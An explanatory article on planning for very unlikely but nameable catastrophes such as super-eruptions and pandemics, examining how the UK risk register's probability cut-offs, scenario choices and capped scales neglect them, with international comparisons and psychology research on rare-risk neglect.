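# Wild-card risks: planning for very unlikely catastrophes that can be named in advance

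## What a wild-card risk is and where it falls between two kinds of planning

A wild-card risk is an event that people can name and describe in advance, that experts judge very unlikely in any given year, and that would do harm on the scale of a country or more. Examples include an asteroid strike and a crop disease that wipes out a staple food worldwide. The term comes from futures studies, a field that helps governments and companies think about how the coming decades might go. Governments find such events hard to plan for. Emergencies that happen more often take priority, and a country's general emergency arrangements leave out much of what each wild-card event would require.

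A very large volcanic eruption shows the difficulty. If an eruption throws enough sulphur into the upper atmosphere, the resulting haze dims sunlight across the world for a year or more, and harvests suffer. Mike Cassidy, a volcanologist, and Lara Mani, who studies global risks, wrote about this danger in *Nature* after the 2022 eruption in Tonga. According to the University of Birmingham, where Cassidy works, they used traces of past eruptions in ice cores to estimate a one-in-six chance of a magnitude-7 eruption in the next hundred years. That is about 0.18%, or roughly one in 550, in any one year. *People need to think bigger about volcanic catastrophes*, an article in the science magazine Eos, reported that a magnitude-7 eruption could be ten times the size of Tonga's, and that past ones had brought abrupt climate change and the collapse of civilisations.

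Much of a national planning office's work is routine risk management. Staff list the serious emergencies that could strike the country, score each one, make someone in a ministry responsible for it and fund plans for it. The UK government publishes its list as the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Officials score natural hazards by their chance of occurring within five years. The eruption has about a 0.9% chance over that period, which is low but still puts it in the second-lowest of the register's five bands.

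Planners leave out the eruption because they prepare for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding "highly unlikely extremes". For volcanoes, that has meant an ash cloud. The Cabinet Office's *Volcanic eruption*, a register entry from before 2026, describes ash drifting into British airspace and disrupting flights, with Iceland as the main concern. The UK government's *Transport hazard summary volcanic eruptions* also treats Iceland as the main source of volcanic risk. Airports and airlines can prepare for that scenario, but preparing for it would not lead anyone to buy grain.

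The official could then try the colleagues responsible for generic resilience, meaning capacities that help in many kinds of emergency, such as reserves, back-up systems, communications and trained responders. The UK government describes this as preparing for the consequences that many risks share, and it keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for the purpose. Much of this would be useful after the eruption, because hospitals would still need supplies and ministers would still need to reach the public. But the main problem would be poor growing seasons in many countries at once, and a stockpile meant for floods and power cuts would be the wrong size and hold mostly the wrong supplies. Someone would need to have worked out beforehand how much food the country could grow in a colder, dimmer year and which of its suppliers would stop exporting, which a general emergency plan gives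 nobody a reason to do.

So the eruption, in its extreme form, is too unlikely for routine risk management and too specific for general resilience to cover. The boundaries are not sharp, since Britain does plan for some rare disasters, including a total failure of the national grid, and general reserves help in almost any disaster. Still, Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told a parliamentary committee that the country was likely to be poorly prepared for high-impact, low-probability risks because the national assessment did not capture them well. Cassidy and Mani, in *The Risk of Huge Volcanic Eruptions*, found no coordinated action or large-scale investment anywhere in the world to prepare for such an eruption. They want better volcano monitoring, more public education and work on manipulating magma, little of which a general emergency plan would include.

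### The origin of the term

The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future in California introduced wild cards to futures studies in a joint 1992 report. They borrowed the name from card games, in which a wild card rarely turns up but can change the result. The American futurist John Petersen brought the idea to many more readers with his 1997 book *Out of the Blue*.

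The early meaning of "wild card" was broad. The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies' *Using the Future* (2025) lists the discovery of penicillin and the collapse of the Soviet Union as past wild cards, and a breakthrough in fusion power as a possible future one. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (Bengston, 2023), a review by a US Forest Service futurist, adds the publication of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that many people credit with starting the modern environmental movement. The institute also requires a wild card to happen fairly quickly and with little warning. Not all futurists agree that a wild card has to be improbable. Bengston cites Elina Hiltunen, who defines wild cards by their speed and importance and leaves probability open.

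That meaning is too broad for disaster planning, because a fusion breakthrough needs no emergency plan and a likely disaster calls for different treatment from an unlikely one. From here on, "wild card" has the narrower sense given at the start, an event that is nameable, very unlikely, harmful and very large. It can happen at any speed, so the term covers both an eruption that might be over in a day and hunger that might last two years.

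### Black swans, unknown unknowns and ignored threats

Calling such events black swans, as people often do, causes confusion. The essayist Nassim Taleb popularised that term in 2007 for an event that has an extreme impact, that nothing in the past convincingly suggested was possible, and that people explain afterwards as though they could have predicted it. The magnitude-7 eruption doesn't fit this definition, because ice cores provide convincing evidence that it is possible. Nor is it an unknown unknown, the phrase that Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, made famous in 2002 for gaps in knowledge that we don't know we have. Volcanologists are aware that they don't know when the next one will come.

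Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016), in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*, use a roulette wheel to make the distinction precise. American wheels have a pocket marked 00 that European wheels lack. A gambler at an American wheel who has only ever seen European ones can't assign 00 any probability, because the possibility has never come to mind. A second gambler, who has heard of American wheels but mistakes this one for a European wheel, has thought of 00 and ruled it out. A third, who knows the wheel is American, gives 00 a probability of 1 in 38. A wild card is like 00 for this third gambler, but much less likely.

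It follows that an event can surprise one person and be a wild card to another who has named it in advance. Bengston recounts that in 1940 Matthew Ridgway, later a general, wrote a war game about a surprise attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. His fellow officers refused to play it because they thought the attack too improbable to base an exercise on, and Japan attacked the following year.

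Risk researchers have disagreed about whether "black swan" should cover cases like that. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, includes events that people know of but judge so improbable that they don't believe they will occur, which comes close to the wild card. Haugen and Vinnem (2015) object that such wide definitions are counterproductive in risk management, and would keep the term for unknown unknowns. For planning, they seem to be right, because calling a nameable event a black swan suggests that it can't be analysed. As Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018) point out, nobody can analyse a true unknown unknown, whereas with a nameable event one can at least ask how often it happens, how bad it would be and what would help.

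The British government ran into this confusion when it commissioned an expert panel on high-impact, low-probability risks in 2010. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Risk Centre contributes to UK government planning* (2012) describes the panel's subject as "black swan events". But the panel's report, the Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2012), concludes that experts can identify most of these risks and describe how likely they are, if officials consult a wide enough range of experts in a structured way.

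Wild cards are also confused with threats that are likely but ignored, which the policy analyst Michele Wucker calls grey rhinos. Pandemics are the clearest case, although they appear on nearly every list of wild cards. Bengston calls COVID-19 a low-probability event in the same sentence that mentions repeated warnings from public health experts. The UK government now gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance within five years, or about 10–44% over a decade if the risk holds steady. UKHSA, the British health security agency, ranks respiratory infections with pandemic potential as its greatest threat, citing likelihood as well as impact. Pandemics were never very unlikely over a decade, as three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century should have made clear. Other entries on the old lists are also out of date. For example, Bengston's table of possible future wild cards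 includes artificial general intelligence, which is now much harder to call very unlikely.

### What "very unlikely" can mean

A low probability can be a measurement or a guess. Researchers based the eruption's probability on counted events, but it is the chance of an eruption of a certain size, and the dimming also depends on how much sulphur comes out. There are no such events to count for a computer virus that destroys all internet-connected data, another item on the Copenhagen list, so any probability given for it is an opinion. The Government Office for Science makes a similar distinction between a storm surge overtopping the Thames Barrier, which specialists understand reasonably well, and severe space weather, which they had identified but still understood little in 2012. It warns officials not to present uncertain probabilities as "known". Experts can also be wrong about what is impossible.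 Before the great Japanese earthquake of 2011, they had not thought that stretch of fault could produce an earthquake of such magnitude.

If a 0.1% probability is a guess, a little research could change the decision, because the probability might turn out to be 1% or one in a million. Another year of study will probably leave a well-measured 0.1% close to 0.1%.

The chance of a catastrophe also depends on the period considered. The eruption has a chance of about 0.9% over a five-year planning cycle and about 14% over an eighty-year life. That helps to explain why Cassidy and Mani, according to the University of Cambridge, complain of a "broad misconception" that the risk of major eruptions is low. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could never recover, at one in six over the next century, and says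 that the risks behind it "are not low in their probability". His figure is the same as the one for the eruption, but it is a personal judgement about events mostly without precedent.

When there are many possible rare disasters, the chance that at least one will happen can also be substantial. If fifty unrelated disasters each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one in a decade would be about 40%. Bengston cites a 2020 Deutsche Bank report that put the chance of at least one of four "massive tail risks" within ten years at one in three.

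### Setting rarity against size

The usual way to compare a rare, huge loss with a common, smaller one is the expected annual loss: the yearly probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. If the eruption would cost a country £200 billion (a figure chosen only for the sum), then

0.0018 × £200 billion = £360 million a year.

A flood that comes one year in ten and does £3.6 billion of damage has the same expected annual loss as the eruption. Most ministers will never see the eruption, but they will see the flood, probably more than once in a career, and they will build walls against it.

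A measure against eruptions should be judged by how much of the £360 million average annual loss it would remove, not by the whole loss. A food plan that cost £5 million a year and cut the damage by 2% would be worth having, because it would save £7.2 million a year on average. If it cut the damage by only 1%, it would save £3.6 million, which is less than it cost. Averages also have a serious weakness when a country might not recover from a loss, because one ruinous loss counts the same in an average as many bearable ones.

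The table gives seven wild cards, running roughly from those with the best evidence for their probability to those with the least.

| Event | Harm | Evidence for the probability | Preparation particular to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid several hundred metres wide hits land | Destruction across a region | Telescope counts of asteroids; craters | Sky surveys; a spacecraft able to deflect it |
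| Storm surge overtops the Thames Barrier | Flooding of much of London | Tide records and storm models, stretched to rarer events | Higher defences; a plan to move very large numbers of people |
| Eruption dims sunlight worldwide | Poor harvests on several continents at once | Ice cores and deposits from past eruptions | Food reserves for a global shortfall; crops that tolerate cold |
| Solar storm stronger than that of 1859 | Long power cuts; loss of satellites | A short instrumental record; traces in tree rings and ice | Spare large transformers; shutdown rules for grid operators |
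| Sudden release of methane from the seabed | Faster warming | Geological record and physical models, both disputed | Monitoring of the seabed and the air above it |
| Disease destroys a staple crop worldwide | Famine | Smaller past outbreaks; expert judgement | Seed banks; resistant varieties ready to plant |
| Virus destroys all internet-connected data | Failure of banking, health and supply systems | Expert judgement only | Offline copies; practice in restarting from them |

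Some of the preparations in the last column would help with more than one risk. Grain stored for an eruption, for example, would also feed people after a crop disease. A spare transformer would help after a solar storm but not after a crop disease.

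## How national risk assessments screen out very unlikely events

The British government's risk register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. Very unlikely events can drop out of that assessment at several points. Others stay in, but only as much milder versions of the original catastrophe. Hilton, who criticises the British method in detail, still considers it more comprehensive than most countries' methods, so other governments probably have similar problems.

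Each government department first looks for risks in its own policy area and writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for each one. Officials in the Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the rest of government, question the scenarios and send them back for scoring. Scientific advisers, senior officials and ministers then review the results. The 2019 assessment contained about 130 risks, each with a lead department responsible for planning, according to the House of Lords report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021).

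The magnitude-7 eruption could be left out of the assessment at the first stage because no department proposes it. A transport or agriculture ministry might not see a distant volcano as its responsibility. Departments also tend to propose risks that have occurred recently. Hilton points out that officials added volcanic ash to the assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, despite plenty of evidence from the eighteenth century that Iceland's volcanoes could cause serious harm.

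### The probability cut-off

Officials then test whether each event qualifies for the assessment. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2024) published an extract from their internal guidance, apparently from the 2019 assessment. Officials wanted evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event would happen in the next year. For attacks, they could instead rely on credible evidence that somebody had the intent and ability to carry one out. The guidance also gives the cut-off as 0.00001%, which is a mistake, because 1 in 100,000 is 0.001%.

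The eruption passes this test easily, since its yearly chance is about one in 550. A bigger one might not, since Hilton describes an eruption large enough to stop food production worldwide as a 1 in 100,000 year event, which is right at the threshold.

A cut-off based on probability alone ignores how many people an event could kill. An event with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing five million people in Britain has an expected loss of 50 deaths a year. If new research halved that probability, officials would drop the event, although its expected loss would still be 25 deaths a year. They would keep an event that kills 200 people once a century, with an expected loss of two deaths a year. Hilton finds the cut-off hard to reconcile with the rules for nuclear power stations. The safety regulator asks stations to keep the risk of killing any one member of the public below about 1 in 100,000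 a year, so their operators have to consider a probability that national planners may disregard even for an event that could kill millions.

Officials could also leave out a risk because its effects resembled those of a more likely one, because its description was too specific to assess, or because there was too little evidence. They would probably have too little evidence to include a computer virus that destroys all internet-connected data, since nobody has seen one. They could exclude a worldwide crop disease if they thought a more likely disruption to food supplies would have similar effects.

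Hilton confirms that officials considered low-probability risks before leaving them out of the assessment. The guidance also describes a list of "risks under review" to reconsider later. But only risks in the assessment went to a lead department for planning.

### How a scenario shrinks

For each remaining risk, the department must choose a scenario, known as the reasonable worst case. The House of Lords committee describes this as a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Officials then score only the chosen scenario, so any worse version they discarded affects neither the likelihood score nor the impact score.

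At this step, a milder ash cloud replaces the extreme eruption. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a chart by one English county's emergency planners, gives "volcanic eruption" a medium impact and a 5–25% likelihood. This rating is sensible for Icelandic ash, but the chart has no separate entry for a larger eruption.

Planners may also choose a scenario based on what they can feasibly prepare for. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist, told a parliamentary committee in 2011 how advisers chose the worst case for influenza. They had considered a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it, but thought it "almost unpreparable for". They used the 1918 Spanish flu instead, because the health service could reasonably plan for it at a reasonable cost.

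That is a fair way to write a hospital plan, but Hilton argues that officials go on to use the scenario as a measure of the risk. Anyone comparing influenza with flooding on the government's chart is therefore partly comparing what each service can be asked to cope with. In another of Hilton's examples, the financial crisis in the 2020 register appears to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than in other government estimates. The Treasury had used a 4.5% chance and a cost of 63% of GDP.

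### Scoring the likelihood

The UK government has changed how far ahead it assesses risks more than once. Before 2019 it kept two assessments, one looking five years ahead at domestic emergencies and another looking twenty years ahead at national security. It merged them in 2019 and shortened the period to two years. The 2022 assessment, on which the 2023 register is based, went back to five years for accidents and natural hazards, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). The government still used that period for those risks in July 2026.

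| | 2019 assessment | Assessment behind the 2023 register | July 2026 register |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period for accidents and natural hazards | Two years | Five years | Five years |
| Period for malicious acts | Two years | Two years | Two years |
| Increase from one likelihood score to the next | Tenfold | Fivefold | Fivefold |

Shortening the assessment period from five years to two lowers the chance of every rare, steady risk in roughly the same proportion, so the ranking of such wild cards stays the same. But a two-year period hides growing risks, such as those from new technologies, and gives little reason to build defences that take a decade. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, defended the two-year period, arguing that officials can describe the near future in more detail. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser,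 disagreed, telling the House of Lords committee: "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer."

The lowest likelihood band is a bigger problem. It covers every event with less than a 0.2% chance of happening over five years, or about 1 in 2,500 a year, and has no stated lower limit. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 3,000 therefore gets the same likelihood score as one with a chance of 1 in 100,000, although it is more than thirty times as likely.

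For many risks, the score also looks more precise than the evidence allows. The committee found that likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which is wider than one band on the current scale. The Cabinet Office gives its scores a confidence rating and shows the uncertainty with lines on each risk's own chart.

### The capped impact scale

Officials score impact up to a maximum of 5. On the scale Hilton set out in 2021, the top score starts at just over 1,000 deaths or £10 billion of economic damage. Each point represents about five times as many deaths, or ten times as much economic damage, as the point below. Hilton calculates that if the scale continued past 5 at the same rate, COVID-19 would score 7 or 8 and the 2008 financial crisis might score 7.

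The table shows how two invented risks would rate when officials combine this scale with the 2026 likelihood bands. Deaths are the only impact included.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance in any year | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 2,000 | 5 million |
| Chance over five years | 9.6% | 0.05% |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Impact score | 5 | 5 |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 | 5,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 500 |

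Officials plot the two scores on a chart called a risk matrix, with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. Both risks would go in the top row. Risk A would share a square with the 2026 register's pandemic from an unknown pathogen, while Risk B would be at the far left, with the least likely risks. Most people treat risks nearer the top right-hand corner as more urgent, so they would deal with A first, even though B's expected loss is 12.5 times larger. If officials extended the scale of deaths beyond a score of 5 in the same fivefold steps, A would still score 5 and B would score 10.

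This comparison gives B a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, which might be a guess for a real wild card. But B has the larger expected loss at any yearly chance above 1 in 125,000, which is lower than the 2019 cut-off. So any event that would kill five million people and that officials thought likely enough to include would outrank A on this measure.

Officials base the overall impact score on seven kinds of harm, which include economic damage, disruption to essential services and environmental damage as well as deaths. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, complained to the House of Lords committee that officials averaged across these, which he did not consider meaningful. An average can make an event look moderate when it is devastating in one respect and mild in others. The UK government says that the most severe consequences largely determine the score in the 2026 register.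 That should help some wild cards reach the top row, although the score cannot distinguish between them within that row.

### From the matrix to a plan

Experts from universities, industry and charities check the scenarios and scores. They could restore scenarios that departments have removed, but the Cabinet Office describes their job mainly as correcting and refining what departments submit. For example, an expert on food supplies may improve the scenario for volcanic ash without anyone raising the possibility of a year of poor harvests.

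A risk's position on the matrix affects the kind of planning it receives. Under guidance that the UK COVID-19 Inquiry published, the most serious risks were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans would do for risks with limited or moderate impact. Officials were to decide case by case whether to plan specifically for risks that were significant but less likely. Most wild cards would fall into this last group, so they are not guaranteed a specific plan. Vallance warned against using a risk's position on the matrix alone to decide how much attention it deserves.

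A single department then leads on each risk, which suits a chemical spill better than a catastrophe that affects every department. The Cabinet Office's emergency planners had no power to audit departments' plans, and Hilton found that the plans varied enormously in quality. Charlotte Pickles told the Lords committee that some departments had done almost no planning for the foreseeable problems a pandemic would cause them.

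Other public bodies are unlikely to catch what the national assessment misses, because many of them copy it. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* found that Scotland's 2018 risk assessment largely replaced British population figures with Scottish ones. Wales relied on the British assessment and Northern Ireland followed its method. Staffordshire's planners use the same five likelihood bands as the national register.

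### The coronavirus case

Pandemic influenza topped the British assessment from 2005 until COVID-19 arrived. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that a pandemic had a 3% chance of happening in any year and could kill 750,000 people. They also had a far smaller scenario for new infectious diseases other than influenza. The inquiry's report gives the figures officials used.

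| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another emerging disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The Cabinet Office estimated in its 2017 public risk register that an emerging infectious disease could cause "up to 100 fatalities", and it named new coronaviruses as an example. By 18 November 2021, according to a House of Lords committee, doctors had recorded COVID-19 as a cause of 166,730 deaths in the United Kingdom, more than 1,600 times that upper limit.

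This error came from the scenario officials chose, not from the probability cut-off. They gave emerging diseases a likelihood score of 4 out of 5 in 2017, the same as influenza. In 2013 an expert committee had advised the health department that an outbreak like that of SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003, was likely, but that "no estimate of likelihood or impact" was possible beyond that. The department nevertheless used SARS as its only model for diseases other than influenza. SARS did not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic, so a scenario based on it could not represent one.

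The two scenarios also rested on opposite assumptions about what the government could do. Officials assumed that contact tracing would control an outbreak of an emerging disease, but for influenza they left countermeasures out of the calculation and planned for half the population to be infected. Neither scenario required a system that could test and trace on the scale of a pandemic. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry concluded that planners had given too little thought to the skills, technology and equipment that a different kind of pandemic would need.

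Officials had warnings. A 2016 exercise simulated a large British outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and produced lessons about quarantine, protective equipment and community testing. Hilton cites academic papers available by 2017 which suggested that pandemics other than influenza could kill millions. The civil servants Hilton interviewed nevertheless thought the official estimates had been justifiable at the time. Katharine Hammond, who ran the assessment from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her unit lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. She expected the government to adapt its existing capabilities.

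Heather Hallett, who chaired the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2024), concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic." The inquiry accepted that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that it made sense to plan for a small outbreak of something like SARS as well. But it rejected the claim that COVID-19 was an unforeseeable black swan, because SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do.

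Officials had two recent coronavirus outbreaks to learn from and still chose a scenario that was far too small. This mistake is easier to make with an event rarer than a pandemic. If the event happens only once in several centuries, officials may have no recent case to check their scenario against.

### What Britain changed afterwards

The House of Lords committee found that the assessment was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks and that the matrix could create false confidence. It wanted risks assessed over five years, unlikely risks assessed over fifteen years as well, and several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms. It preferred to organise most planning around the consequences that emergencies share, but it also asked for a short, separate list of risks that would have very high consequences or need specialised planning.

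The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the assessment for the government in the same year. It recommended that officials put more weight on impact and on how well prepared the country was, because likelihood is hard to estimate. The inquiry later agreed. This change would stop officials from dismissing a catastrophe because of a doubtful probability estimate, but it would make it harder to decide which catastrophes to prioritize. An event with a 1 in 500 yearly chance deserves more money than an equally bad one at 1 in 500,000 if preparations would work equally well for both.

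The government has made some of these changes. It has returned to a five-year period, but the method the Cabinet Office published in 2023 does not include an additional fifteen-year assessment. Officials now add scenarios when a different version of a risk would have substantially different effects or need different planning, so coastal, river and surface-water flooding have separate entries. They also made the pandemic scenario more general in 2022.

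The UK COVID-19 Inquiry still recommended in 2024 that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range. In a reply updated in June 2025, the UK Government (2025) said it had reformed the assessment extensively but had to go further. It also described internal plans for each catastrophic risk, setting out what the Cabinet Office and the lead department would do.

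These changes have improved the coverage of pandemics most. The 2026 register includes a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen, with up to half the population falling ill. Officials lacked that entry in 2019. But they still discard highly unlikely extremes, stop the impact scale at 5 and put every likelihood below 0.2% in one band, so the treatment of the extreme eruption has improved little.

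### Germany, the United States and Canada

In 2012 Germany analysed the kind of scenario that Britain left out. The Robert Koch Institute, the country's public health institute, and other federal agencies worked through a pandemic of an invented virus called Modi-SARS. In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people in Asia, reaches Germany with travellers and kills about one in ten of those who fall ill. It causes at least 7.5 million deaths in Germany over three years and three waves. The analysts discussed school closures, quarantine and shortages of protective equipment, and expected such an event once in 100 to 1,000 years. That likelihood would fall in the second or third of the five bands on the current British scale.

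The federal government sent the analysis to parliament, which published it in January 2013, but little happened. The German cabinet decided to create a national reserve of protective equipment only in June 2020, after hospitals had run short. The scenario's invented virus was much deadlier than the one that causes COVID-19, but the analysis had identified the shortages. Better screening would not have helped, because the risk had passed the screen. Germany's states run most of its health and disaster services, and nobody had a duty to turn the analysis into purchases.

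The American government took a more numerical approach. The *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2011* (2015), an unclassified account of the country's first such assessment, describes how analysts compared natural disasters, accidents and attacks by making low, best and high estimates of their frequency and consequences. Readers can use these figures to calculate expected losses and to see differences in size between catastrophes that would all get the top score on a five-point scale.

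The American thresholds for including an event also depended more on size than on rarity. In a public summary of December 2011, the Department of Homeland Security counted earthquakes, floods, hurricanes and wildfires only if they caused more than $100 million in direct losses. A minimum loss does not exclude wild cards, but the choice of which events to assess can. The summary's seven natural hazards include volcanic eruptions and space weather but not asteroid impacts. Its only human pandemic is influenza, as in Britain. The analysts treated a pandemic that would cost about $625 billion as a less likely worst case rather than as their main scenario.

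Canada's method resembles the British one. Under its All Hazards Risk Assessment, which dates from the early 2010s, federal departments choose scenarios and rate their likelihood and their effects on people, the economy, the environment, security, society and the country's reputation. Canada publishes less than Britain about rare events. Its first public National Risk Profile, in 2023, focused on earthquakes, wildfires and floods.

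In *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk* (2023), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson found that governments leave almost all of the largest risks out of their national assessments and seldom justify the assumptions behind their rankings. Using a set of example risks, they showed that the results depend on the period covered, the choice of scenario, the decision rule and the discount rate, which is how much less a future harm counts than a present one.

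Boyd and Wilson then discounted future harm heavily and counted only people already alive, assumptions that should favour leaving global catastrophes out of national registers. The catastrophes still seemed far more important than their absence from the registers would suggest. Many of the probabilities in such a comparison are expert judgements, so it cannot rank the risks reliably. But the result does make it hard to argue that the omitted risks are too small to matter.

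### The case for leaving risks out

The best defence of the British method is that the assessment was never meant to list every risk. The Cabinet Office says it chooses risks to represent the wider range, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share. Adding a risk takes work, because a department has to write a scenario, estimate seven kinds of harm and defend its figures to experts. Without a minimum probability, the list could grow indefinitely, since anyone can think of another very unlikely catastrophe.

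A longer risk register is also less useful to its readers. In the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), David Blagden, who studies international security, pointed out that the government's list had grown from 15 categories in 2010 to 20 in 2015 and 38 in 2020. He suspected that ministers added risks partly to avoid blame, and argued that a register covering the whole world gives no priorities. The government's list has since grown to 95 entries.

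Choosing representative risks works well when a wild card resembles something more common. For example, a hospital that buys generators to prepare for an ordinary national power failure can also run them after an extreme solar storm. But this approach works badly when a wild card, like the extreme eruption, would require different preparations or the same ones on a much larger scale.

Officials already have a test that could separate these cases. Under guidance that the UK COVID-19 Inquiry published, a steering group considered whether a newly proposed risk had "unique consequences" that no other entry captured. But the same guidance excluded any risk with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, however unusual its consequences. Even with such a cut-off, the short additional list that the Lords committee proposed could hold the catastrophes that no ordinary entry represents, without lengthening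 the main register.

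## Why people and institutions neglect rare catastrophes

Officials who ignore any event with a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000 are treating its probability as zero. Many people also treat very small probabilities as zero when they make decisions about their own money. Politicians and civil servants also have their own reasons to ignore a rare catastrophe, even when they know its probability. Rarity alone can't explain the neglect, because some very unlikely dangers, such as terrorist attacks, get more attention than their probability seems to justify.

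### Treating a small chance as no chance

In laboratory studies in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones (*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, 1977). Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, because a household can pay for a small loss out of savings but a large one could ruin it. The researchers suggested that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. They also suggested that a loss ten times as large feels less than ten times as bad. Later studies found a somewhat weaker effect, according to Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure*.

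McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss at every probability except 1%. At 1%, where the expected loss was four cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than that. The split persisted when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and ran 50 rounds. People had some opportunity to learn, because a loss with a 1% probability has about a 40% chance of happening at least once in 50 rounds.

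Small stakes are probably not the cause of this split. Forty dollars is very little compared with the losses in a national disaster, and 1% is more than five times the yearly chance of a magnitude-7 eruption. But *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports the same split in an experiment with large sums and very small probabilities, where many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts.

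Fewer people in that experiment refused to pay when the probability was ambiguous, as it is for most wild cards. But *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), which combines the results of many earlier studies, links lower payments to studies that gave people no probability at all. The two results may be consistent because people can learn from even a vague probability that there is a danger. Without one, they have to rely on what they have seen, which usually doesn't include a rare event.

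Ignoring a rare risk can also be fairly sensible. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people would weigh the risk correctly if they knew its probability, but that finding out takes too much time or money. A homeowner with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing £200,000 has an expected annual loss of £20, which might not justify a day of reading about hazards. A government has less of an excuse, because if a million homes face the same risk, their expected loss is £20 million a year, and one study can inform all the owners.

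A rare risk may be harder to dismiss when it is described over a longer period. A flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once in thirty years. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) suggests that describing the risk this way could lead more people to buy flood insurance, but leaves open whether the effect lasts.

### Learning from an uneventful past

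People often judge a danger from their own experience instead of from published odds. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether this changes their decisions. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between two gambles that paid in points worth two cents each. Half read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click them as often as they liked, seeing one possible result each time, before choosing a button to play for money.

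| Choice | Option | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lose 3 points for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 | Certain loss | 64% | 28% |
| Gain 3 points for certain, or take a 10% chance of gaining 32 | 10% chance | 48% | 20% |
| Take a 25% chance of gaining 3 points, or a 2.5% chance of gaining 32 | 2.5% chance | 64% | 12% |
| Gain 3 points for certain, or take an 80% chance of gaining 4 | 80% chance | 36% | 88% |

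The choice in the top row is like buying insurance, since a student could give up three points to avoid a small chance of losing 32. Most students who read the odds gave up the points, but most who learned by sampling took the risk. In the bottom row, the rare event is the 20% chance of getting nothing, which the samplers largely ignored. Across all six problems in the experiment, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

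The typical student sampled each problem only about fifteen times, and 78% of the samplers saw the rare result less often than its true odds implied. A career can also be too short to show how common a rare disaster is. An official who works for forty years has about a 93% chance of retiring without a magnitude-7 eruption having happened anywhere in the world during that time.

Researchers disagree about whether small samples fully explain why people underweight rare events. If they do, a long record of eruptions, such as an ice core, should correct the mistake. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that sampling error is only part of the explanation. If they are right, officials could know how often eruptions happen and still act as though they were rarer.

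These results apply only partly to governments. Hertwig and colleagues defined rare events as those with a probability of 20% or less, so most of their rare events would be in the top two likelihood bands of the British register. A risk register is also a written description, and people who read the odds in these experiments tended to give rare events too much weight. The results therefore apply better to a minister who relies on memory than to one who reads the register.

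Organisations may behave differently from individuals. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *To increase efforts to dealt with catastrophic risks*, quotes a study of firms that bought insurance against terrorism. When the price rose by 10%, the firms bought only 2.4% less, a slightly smaller drop than for ordinary property insurance. Most homeowners, by contrast, don't buy catastrophe cover voluntarily, and those who do are very sensitive to its price. Firms and governments can employ people to think about rare losses, so laboratory results probably exaggerate how much a well-staffed organisation would neglect them.

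### Why preparation wins few votes

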